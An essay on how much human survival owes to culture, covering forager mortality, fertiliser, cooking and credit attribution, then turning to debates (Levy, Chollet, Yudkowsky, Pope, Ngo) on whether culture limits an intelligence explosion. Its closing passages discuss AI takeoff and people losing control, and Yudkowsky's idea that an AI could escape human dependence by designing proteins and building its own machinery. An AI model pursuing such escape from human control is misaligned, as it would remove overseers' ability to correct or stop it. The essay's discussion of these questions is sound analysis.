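Foragers with little or no modern medicine or bought food give the best idea of how long people live without industry or farming. In *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers*, Gurven and Kaplan (2007) compared death rates in small foraging and gardening societies around the world. In *Mortality, Senescence, and Life Span*, Gurven and Gomes (2017) reported that, on average, only 57% of children in the foraging groups lived to 15. Those who did could expect to live almost 38 more years, and women who reached 45 usually lived about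 20 more. Gurven and Kaplan concluded that the human body lasts about 68 to 78 years even without modern medicine. Foragers' life expectancy at birth is about 31, largely because so many die as children.

*Human mortality improvement in evolutionary context* (Burger, Baudisch and Vaupel, 2012) compares average mortality among five foraging peoples with mortality in Japan and Sweden. A 30-year-old forager had the same chance of dying within a year as a 72-year-old in Japan. Swedish life expectancy was about 32 in 1800, hardly better than the foragers', but rose to 52 by 1900 and 82 by about 2010. Most of the improvement happened within the last four of roughly 8,000 human generations, much too fast for genetic change to explain it.

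Gurven and Gomes also compare foragers with modern Americans at different ages. The table's last column converts their ratios into the share of forager deaths that would not happen at American death rates.

| Age | Foragers' death rate compared with Americans' | Share of deaths avoided at American rates |
|---|---|---|
| First year | More than 30 times as high | Over 96% |
| Early childhood | More than 100 times | Over 99% |
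| Late teens | More than 10 times | Over 90% |
| 50 | 5 times | 80% |
| 60 | About 4 times | About 75% |
| 70 | 3 times | 67% |

Even in this one comparison, the result differs between toddlers and grandmothers. The comparison also doesn't show which tools made the difference, because the improvements that Burger and colleagues list, in living standards, education, sanitation, medicine, housing and nutrition, all happened at about the same time. Some of the gain seems to have come from small changes. "It's amazing what clean water and a bit of extra food gets you," Burger told Science News, in *Living longer comes easier*. Foragers who received a little Western medicine and some extra food had death rates roughly like those of Sweden in the nineteenth century or Japan in 1947.

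Recent foragers may have lived longer than their distant ancestors. Most of the groups anthropologists studied were growing, by about 1% a year on average. At that rate, a band of 100 would have two million descendants after a thousand years, so earlier foragers must have died younger, had fewer children or suffered occasional disasters. Gurven and Gomes calculate that with births unchanged, survival to age 15 would have to fall from 57% to 41% for the population to stop growing. *High adult mortality among Hiwi hunter-gatherers* (2007) suggests that the Hiwi of Venezuela, whose adults often died violently, may be a better guide to the Old Stone Age than other foragers. If so, the gap between ancient and modern death rates is even wider than the table shows.

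A more basic limitation is that foragers also have shared knowledge and tools, so their death rates show what farming, industry and medicine add to a foraging life, not how people would manage with no culture. Chimpanzees, which have far less culture, live about 15 years on average in the wild, but they are a poor stand-in for people without tools. At Ngogo in Uganda, where fruit is plentiful and chimpanzees have no natural predators, their life expectancy is almost 33, about the same as a forager's, although researchers have probably missed some deaths there. *Human uniqueness?*, a comparison of chimpanzees with small-scale societies, finds that foragers' babies are more likely than chimpanzees to die in their first year.

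Captive chimpanzees benefit from human tools without understanding them. Food, protection and veterinary care raise the share that survive to 15 from 35% to 64%, which is similar to the share among human foragers. But a captive chimpanzee aged 45 can expect only about seven more years, compared with 20 for a forager woman of the same age. People age more slowly than chimpanzees, presumably for genetic reasons. Modern medicine can therefore keep a person alive to 82 only because human bodies already age slowly.

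### How many people foraging could feed

Tools also allow many more people to live at the same time. A U.S. Census Bureau table of historical estimates puts the world's population at between one and ten million in 10,000 BC, around the beginning of farming. These are educated guesses, since there were no censuses. *Reconstructing the biogeography of a hunter-gatherer planet using machine-learning* uses data on how the population density of recorded foraging peoples varied with climate and geography to predict how many foragers would live in each part of the world. The total is 6.1 million, give or take two million. Today's population of about 8.3 billion is more than 1,300 times as large.

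The paper treats its total as an upper bound for prehistory because the recorded peoples probably include the densest foraging societies that ever existed. But farmers had taken much of the best land before anthropologists arrived, so the model may underestimate how many foragers that land could support. *Global hunter-gatherer population densities constrained by influence of seasonality on diet composition* (Zhu, Galbraith and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates densities from the food that plants and animals would provide, because statistics alone can't easily separate the influence of climate from that of everything that varies with it.

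Six million is less than 0.1% of the present population, so it is reasonable to credit farming and industry with 99.9% of human survival when comparing a world with farming to one without. This comparison doesn't predict what would happen if farming stopped tomorrow. Far fewer than six million people might live through the first year by foraging, because hardly anyone knows how to do it and much of the wild game has gone. If the survivors could start again, however, they would plant crops the next spring.

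Energy use is easier to measure than survival, but it shows what people consume rather than what they need to survive. Hamilton (2025), in *Scaling the human niche*, reports that people use an average of 3,600 watts each outside their bodies, for things such as transport, heating and industry. National averages range from 200 watts in South Sudan to 26,000 in Qatar, which is more than 300 times what a resting body needs. Qataris use almost three times as much energy as Americans, who use 9,500 watts each, but they do not live proportionally longer.

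### Losing fertiliser, then losing industry

Without synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, farmers could lose much of the harvest from their existing fields. Plants need nitrogen to make protein, but most crops cannot take it from the air. The Haber-Bosch process, developed in Germany before the First World War, makes ammonia for fertiliser by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this fertiliser was feeding 48% of the world's people. Vaclav Smil had earlier estimated about 40%.

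Such estimates assume that people go on eating much as they do now. Given time, they could eat less meat, return more manure and sewage to the fields, and grow more beans and clover, whose roots house bacteria that capture nitrogen. These changes would feed some of the 48%, but probably not all, since clover takes up land that could grow wheat. Researchers at Rothamsted in England have grown wheat since 1843 on a strip of land that gets no fertiliser or manure. The strip yields about one tonne per hectare, compared with about eight on an ordinary British farm. A farmer without fertiliser would do better, because she would rotate her crops and spread manure.

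Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) estimated how crop yields would change if the world lost industry in general, not just fertiliser, for example because a solar storm or cyberattack destroyed electricity grids. They fitted a statistical model to maize, rice, soybean and wheat yields around the world, then used it to predict yields without industrial inputs such as fertiliser, pesticides and fuel for machinery. In the first year, while farmers rationed their remaining stocks, yields would fall by 15 to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks ran out, yields would be 35 to 48% lower than they are with industry. Some parts of Europe, Asia and the Americas would lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose much less because their farmers use fewer of these inputs.

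Losing all these inputs reduces yields by no more than the share of people that fertiliser alone is supposed to feed, which is odd. One likely reason is that the model was trained on data from today's farms. A farm that uses little fertiliser may still have soil enriched in earlier years, good seed and a market town nearby, so its yields are probably higher than they would be after decades without industry.

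People could also lose 40% of the harvest without getting fewer calories, if they ate all the crops that remained. Emily Cassidy and colleagues calculated in 2013 that people directly eat about 55% of the calories in the world's crops. Another 36% go to animals, which return about an eighth of them as meat, milk and eggs, and the rest go mainly to biofuel and industry. People therefore get about 59 of every 100 calories that farmers now grow, slightly less than the 60 that would remain after a 40% loss.

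But somebody would have to get the grain to them, and the disaster that stopped the fertiliser plants would also stop trains, mills and water pumps. A city can starve while wheat rots a few hundred miles away. Moersdorf's team modelled only yields, so deaths could be much higher or much lower than its percentages suggest, depending mostly on whether people managed to restore transport and share food.

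### Whether people need cooked food

Humans may have a biological need for cooked food. Brains and guts both use a great deal of energy, and Richerson and Boyd describe a theory that humans could support large brains because their guts became shorter. A short gut can't extract enough from bulky leaves and raw roots, so people have to eat concentrated food or process their food first. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking was the crucial step, and that humans can no longer thrive on raw food in the wild.

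Heat loosens starch and unfolds proteins, which makes both easier to digest. In one small study, researchers fed eggs to patients whose small intestines emptied into a bag, then measured the undigested protein. The patients digested 91% of the protein in cooked eggs but only 51% in raw ones. Rachel Carmody and colleagues, including Wrangham, found that mice kept more weight on cooked meat or sweet potato than on the same food raw, and that cooking helped more than pounding.

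The main evidence on people comes from Corinna Koebnick and colleagues (1999), who surveyed 513 people in Germany who had eaten raw-food diets for an average of 3.7 years. Men had lost about 10 kilograms and women about 12. About 15% of the men and 25% of the women were underweight. Among women under 45, about 30% had partly or completely stopped menstruating, and this was more common among those who ate almost nothing cooked. Women who have stopped menstruating usually cannot conceive, so a whole population on this diet might have too few children to replace itself.

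These people also had supermarkets, with oils, nuts and fruit bred to be large and sweet. Foragers would find a raw diet much harder. But the participants had chosen the diet, many presumably to lose weight, and most ate little or no meat. The survey had no comparison group eating the same foods cooked, so we can't separate the effect of rawness from that of eating few calories. Most participants were not underweight, and most of the younger women still menstruated. The results suggest that strict raw diets often impair fertility, but they don't suggest that a person without a fire will starve.

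Food can also be made easier to eat without cooking. Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman (2016) had volunteers chew raw goat meat and root vegetables. They estimated that replacing a third of a diet of raw roots with meat would have let early humans chew about 13% less often and 15% less forcefully. Slicing the meat and pounding the roots would have reduced chewing by roughly another 5% and force by another 12%. Fermentation softens food too, and Arctic peoples traditionally ate a lot of raw meat and fat. This weakens the case that humans depend on fire, but not the case that they depend on culture, because people also have to learn how to make a sharp stone flake or ferment fish safely.

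Cooking's role in human evolution is less certain than people's present need for it. Wrangham dates cooking to nearly two million years ago, when human bodies became larger and teeth smaller, but archaeologists have found clear signs of regular fire use only from much later. Richerson and Boyd cite a waterlogged site from about 780,000 years ago where people seem to have eaten plants that required cooking. Ana Navarrete and colleagues (2011) compared 100 species of mammals and found no sign that those with bigger brains have smaller guts, which counts against the proposed trade-off between brain and gut size.

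Whichever theory is right, people depend on cooking in a different way than they depend on a power grid. Someone who has learned from her culture how to light a fire and roast a root can do both alone for the rest of her life. To use a power grid, she needs many strangers to keep it working.

### Waring and Wood on culture and genes

In 2025 two researchers at the University of Maine made a much broader claim. Waring and Wood, in *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution*, argue that culture is replacing genes as the main way in which people inherit solutions to their problems. They begin with a formula that breeders use to predict how fast a trait will change:

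Δ*Z* = *h*²*S*/*G*

Δ*Z* is the change in the trait per unit of time. *h*² is the share of the trait's variation that people inherit, *S* is how strongly selection favours some versions over others, and *G* is the time between generations. A human generation takes perhaps 25 years, but someone can learn a better way to store grain and teach it to a neighbour a year later. If *h*² and *S* were the same in both cases, the practice would spread 25 times as fast as a gene. Waring and Wood think people often raise *S* and *h*² as well, because they can choose whom to copy and correct learners' mistakes.

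Culture can therefore solve a problem before genes have time to adapt. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* gives the examples of eyeglasses, which correct poor eyesight that natural selection might otherwise have weeded out, and caesarean sections, which save mothers and babies who would once have died. Waring and Wood add that such solutions can increase dependence. A daughter born by caesarean may inherit the narrow pelvis that made the operation necessary, and is then more likely to need a caesarean herself.

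The examples are good evidence that particular people owe their lives to culture. But the formula measures speed, and a fast process is not necessarily the one that matters most for staying alive. Heart valves, for example, have changed little for millions of years, yet nobody can live without them. Perreault's comparison of how fast people and other mammals spread has the same limitation.

Waring and Wood also propose an index of how far the transition has gone. It divides the variation in a trait that culture explains by the variation that culture and genes explain together. A value near 1 would mean that nearly all the inherited differences between people are cultural. But differences between people are a poor guide to how much they depend on culture. If every hospital in the world became equally good and everyone could reach one, access to hospitals would explain none of the variation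 in survival, although closing them would kill millions. The index could therefore fall while people came to depend on hospitals more.

Waring asks whether a person's genes or her country matters more for how her life turns out. For many people the country probably matters more, since a child born in Sweden is much more likely to reach adulthood than one born in South Sudan. This may be partly because people's genes are so alike. Almost every baby has genes that build a working heart and lungs, while countries differ enormously in their hospitals and water supplies.

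Some cultural solutions also fix problems that culture caused. Waring and Wood's list includes dieticians, who deal with the effects of abundant food, and wisdom-tooth removal, which became more necessary when people stopped wearing down and losing their other teeth. Counting these remedies as gains without subtracting the original harm would exaggerate how much culture helps.

They are more cautious about the present than the headlines suggest, saying that the transition is "far from complete" and that "genotype still plays an overwhelmingly large role" in human traits. In *Long-term gene–culture coevolution and the human evolutionary transition* (2021), they noted the rival view that genes constrain culture by shaping what people can learn and want. They now think this describes only the earliest stage, when people had little culture. But a practice that nobody could learn, or that left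 its followers without children or converts, would still die out.

### Why the shares can add up to 195%

Even with perfect data, there would be no single percentage of survival that people owe to shared tools. An invented example shows why. Suppose a valley can support the following numbers of people:

| | Without inherited tools | With inherited tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 0 | 0 |
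| With reasoning | 5 | 100 |

People who can reason but have inherited no tools can feed only five of the valley's 100 people. People with tools but no reasoning all die, because they can't tell when to plant or how to mend a plough. If the valley starts with both, losing its tools reduces the population by 95, and losing reasoning reduces it by 100. Tools therefore seem to account for 95% of survival and reasoning for 100%, which adds up to 195%.

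The percentages add up to more than 100 because ninety-five of the people need both tools and reasoning, so we have counted them twice. Similarly, everyone would die without water and everyone would die without oxygen, and no one tries to divide the credit between them. Percentages like these add up to 100 only when each factor works separately. For example, if one field feeds 40 people and another feeds 60 others, losing the 40-person field leaves 40% of them without food and losing the 60-person field leaves 60% without food, regardless of the order in which the fields are lost.

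We can make the shares add up by imagining that the valley gains reasoning and tools one at a time. If reasoning comes first, it raises the population from zero to five, and tools then add 95. If tools come first, they add nothing, and reasoning then adds all 100. Averaging the two orders gives tools (95 + 0)/2 = 47.5 and reasoning (5 + 100)/2 = 52.5. Economists call this average the Shapley value, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains when people work together. It is the only rule that meets a short list of conditions, including that the shares add up to the total and that a factor that never makes any difference gets nothing.

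For anyone who accepts those conditions, 47.5 is the tools' fair share of the credit. Without tools, 95 people would die. Those 95 need both tools and reasoning, so the inhabitants can't be divided into 47.5 who owe their lives to tools and 52.5 who owe them to reasoning. The average also gives equal weight to an order that could never have happened, because nobody can inherit tools before somebody has thought of them.

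The shares also depend on how we divide up the factors. Suppose we count the valley's tools as two factors, ploughs and wells, and neither is any use without the other. Reasoning alone still supports five people, and the other 95 need reasoning, ploughs and wells. Each factor gets a third of the credit for those 95, and reasoning keeps the credit for its five. Reasoning's share falls from 52.5 to 36.7 and the combined share for tools rises from 47.5 to 63.3, even though we have only relabelled the tools and the valley still feeds as many people as before.

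The numbers change if people can rebuild. If the five survivors had children and reinvented enough in a century for the valley to support 30, the long-run loss from removing tools would be 70 rather than 95, and tools' average contribution would then be 35. A government deciding how much grain to store would need to know how many people could not feed themselves in the first year, before anyone could reinvent the plough, and the average doesn't measure that.

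## What human dependence on culture implies about AI

In the imaginary valley, people who could reason but had inherited no tools could feed only five of the hundred inhabitants. Several writers think a clever machine could face a similar limit. They were responding to the fear of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine slightly better than people at designing AI designs a better one, which does the same, until people lose control. People who fear this often say that intelligence gave humans their power over other animals. If that power came mostly from culture, a machine that was merely cleverer than a person might not achieve much.

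### Levy on machines without culture

The philosopher Neil Levy (2016), in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, gives a detailed version of this argument. It has five steps:

1. People have outdone other animals mainly because they accumulate culture. They also needed intelligence, but it would not have been enough.
2. So a machine with great intelligence and no culture would probably not outdo humanity intellectually.
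3. Machines could acquire culture, however, and would then probably outdo people as they are now.
4. A culture solves problems better when its members think differently and test one another's ideas.
5. Machines with culture would therefore have a reason to keep people alive, and well enough to go on contributing ideas.

For the first step, Levy relies on Boyd's team and the explorers who starved where local people lived well. He also cites an experiment in which adults used a rake with its tines pointing down to pull sweets towards them, and many slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over and did better, but children copied the adults. Levy infers that copying has served people better than working things out.

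The second step doesn't follow from the first. As Levy admits, people can outcompete birds without learning to fly, so machines might outcompete people without the thing that made people successful. He answers that we expect intelligence to bring power because we wrongly think it explains our own success. He calls this the Martian intuition, after *The Martian*, the film in which a stranded astronaut survives by scientific ingenuity. But even if this is a bad reason for thinking intelligence powerful, that doesn't show that intelligence is weak.

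The fourth step is more plausible. A scientist who looks only for evidence in favour of her own theory judges it badly, but her rivals are eager to find its faults. Differences of opinion also help when nobody is arguing. Suppose an AI's forecasts typically miss by 10 points and a person's by 15, and their errors are unrelated. The best weighted average of their forecasts would typically miss by about 8.3 points, so the AI gains by consulting someone less accurate than itself. A copy of the AI would make the same errors, so averaging their forecasts would leave the typical miss at 10 points. A different AI, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, would reduce it to about 7.1.

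People would therefore be most worth consulting if machines had few other sources of independent opinion. Levy concedes that machines might simulate diverse opinions, though he thinks consulting people may be more efficient. Even then, machines would have a reason to look after only the people whose ideas were useful to them, perhaps a few thousand out of 8.3 billion. Other aims could also outweigh that reason, just as governments let loggers cut down rainforests that they know may contain undiscovered medicines.

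### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, went further than Levy in a 2017 essay called *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that human intelligence is mostly "contained not in our brain but in our civilization", including its books, computers and mathematics. He said that a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and that people with very high IQs don't take over the world. Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI eventually, but thought that such an AI, like any one person, could not build something greater than itself. He said that civilisation has long been improving its own problem-solving, yet progress has stayed roughly linear because when one part of the system speeds up, other parts hold it back.

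Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of an intelligence explosion, answered François Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objected that Chollet's reasoning would also rule out human beings. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too and have never built a rocket, yet people have walked on the Moon.

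The Moon landing needed both human brains and human culture, just as the valley's harvest needed both reasoning and ploughs. Chollet could rightly answer that culture took people to the Moon, since people with much the same brains lived for tens of thousands of years without rockets. Yudkowsky could rightly reply that no chimpanzee could have learned rocketry from any culture.

Yudkowsky's reply about gifted people is stronger. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so his failure to take over the world is weak evidence of what a machine with such a brain could do.

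His best example is the board game Go. Human masters learn from stronger players and a vast record of old games, and not even the most talented could reinvent all of that alone. The program AlphaGo Zero started without any human games and became far better than any human after playing against itself for three days. But Go has fixed rules, and a program can play a huge number of games and get each result immediately. A machine testing whether a new manioc recipe caused nerve damage might have to wait years for the result, however fast it computed, unless it could work out the answer from chemistry that people had already recorded.

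Yudkowsky also mentions a game in which the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who were led by four chess masters and chose their moves together online. The game suggests that people are bad at combining their thinking. But Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players, so his win isn't evidence that one mind can do without culture.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the world economy has grown exponentially, not linearly. He broadly agreed that recent science has advanced at a steady rate, but blamed this on human bureaucracies, which he would not expect to slow down a single machine.

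### Short lives and slow teaching

People need culture partly because they die and have to teach their children almost everything again. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky contrasts this teaching with copying and pasting. In Henrich's model, small groups lose hard skills because people copy them imperfectly. But a copied program performs exactly as well as the original, so one working copy is enough to keep a skill.

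Exact copying also removes the lucky variation that lets a learner surpass her teacher. If copying involves no loss (α = 0) and no spread (β = 0), Henrich's formula gives zero change in each generation. Machines would then need other sources of improvement, such as experiments, further training or differences between models. Exact copying would therefore help machines preserve knowledge, but it would also make the diversity that Levy describes more useful to them.

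### Slower progress or faster

Magnus Vinding argues in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”* that a machine would have to master a great many tools and skills before it could outdo a civilisation that already has them. He thinks the ability to achieve goals comes from a large collection of tools, of which the brain is only one, and that people don't expect a country's GDP to explode once it reaches a certain level. A more advanced society would also be harder to overtake, because its members would be more capable. One of the people he was answering drew the opposite conclusion, that better tools increase the advantage of whoever is slightly more intelligent than the competition.

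*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using artefacts. In these terms, Vinding and his opponent disagree about how quickly an intelligent machine could acquire techne. The machine would start with an advantage that no stranded explorer had, because people have already written much of it down.

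In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but expects progress to accelerate, because scientists use each new tool to build better ones. He adds that simulating a larger and faster population of average people would speed up discovery. If people succeeded because many minds shared ideas, a company that can run a million minds at once has reason to expect fast progress.

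Some forecasters take the sudden rise of human technology as a precedent for a sudden jump in AI abilities, sometimes called a sharp left turn. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) argues that the cause of the human jump does not apply to AI. Pope estimates that a brain adjusts itself about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while natural selection changes the species' genes once. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. Pope calculates that if culture saved even a ten-thousandth of that learning, knowledge would build up roughly 100,000 times as fast as it had through genes.

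AI developers can't make a comparable gain by preserving learning that would otherwise be lost, because they don't train billions of models briefly and then delete them. Pope still thinks AI could improve quickly if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data, but he expects a less abrupt change than culture caused.

His account doesn't explain why only humans gained so much from culture, when other animals also learn from one another. AI models also lose some of what they work out, because a model normally starts a new conversation without the solutions it found in earlier ones, unless someone has saved them. If large numbers of AI agents began to store and improve one another's discoveries, they might remove a bottleneck much like the one culture removed for humans.

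Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, expects smoother progress for a different reason, which Richard Ngo quotes and criticises in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He argues that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than for accumulating technology, so it could easily have missed a small change that would have made them much better at the latter. But developers are always trying to make AI more useful, so they should find such changes early.

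Ngo replies that researchers overlook things too, as when many dismissed neural networks after an influential critique. He also suggests that culture may become useful quite abruptly as copying becomes more accurate. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a technique correctly, it lasts about ten copies on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it lasts about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. Small improvements in copying could therefore produce large gains, even if developers were looking for them all along. Ngo considers these arguments speculative and says they moved him only slightly towards expecting very fast progress.

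### The premises in late 2026

Levy imagined that machines would become intelligent first and might acquire culture later. Developers have instead trained models on much of what people have written, so the models begin with a large part of human culture. His claim that intelligence without culture is weak may still be true, but it is no longer very reassuring, because it doesn't apply to the leading AI systems.

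Bakshi (2026) makes a newer version of the claim in *What General Intelligence Requires*. He lists cultural transmission among 23 requirements for general intelligence and argues that making models larger cannot meet them all. He contrasts a model's static training with the way people add to their knowledge over generations. That may fairly describe a single model, but developers train its successors on newer text, some of it written by earlier models, so knowledge can accumulate across successive models even if each one stays the same.

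AI models have also begun to outdo people at some intellectual work, including proving theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove. But these models learned from human mathematics, so their proofs don't show that they could have succeeded without culture. To find out how much a model needs human mathematics, researchers would have to train one with none of it beyond the rules of logic. AlphaGo Zero passed a similar test, though only for Go, which it learned from the rules without studying human games.

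Learning from the same written record may also lead models to reach similar ideas. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026), researchers can use a field's publications to predict which discoveries independent people will make almost simultaneously. If models that have learned from the same papers likewise tend to reach the same ideas, they would gain less from consulting one another.

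Chollet thought that only civilisation as a whole could build a superhuman AI. The new theorems weaken his case, because mathematicians working together had failed to prove them. It is hard to see why machines could advance mathematics but not AI research, although proving a theorem is different from designing a better AI. Chollet was right that improving AI would involve much more than one machine, because it still takes researchers, chip factories and a great deal of money.

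Levy's claim that machines can acquire culture has held up well. AI agents now work in large teams and pick up habits from one another. This is social learning, but it becomes cumulative culture only if later agents improve on the habits they copy.

A group of agents that copy their neighbours also has fewer independent opinions than members, which supports Levy's view that machines could benefit from outsiders. However, people's opinions may be less independent if they get their ideas from the same few models.

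It is harder to tell whether people still improve on what machines can do alone. Researchers would need to compare mixed teams of people and AI models with equally large teams of different AI models. A contest between people and machines wouldn't settle the question, because the losers might still have ideas that would help the winners.

For now, machines depend on people in a more basic way than Levy's argument requires. No model can make its own chips or run the power stations that supply it, so it needs shared tools at least as much as a city dweller does. Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently capable AI could escape this dependence by designing proteins and building its own machinery from them. Until a machine can do something like this, it needs people to keep it running, whether or not their ideas are useful to it.
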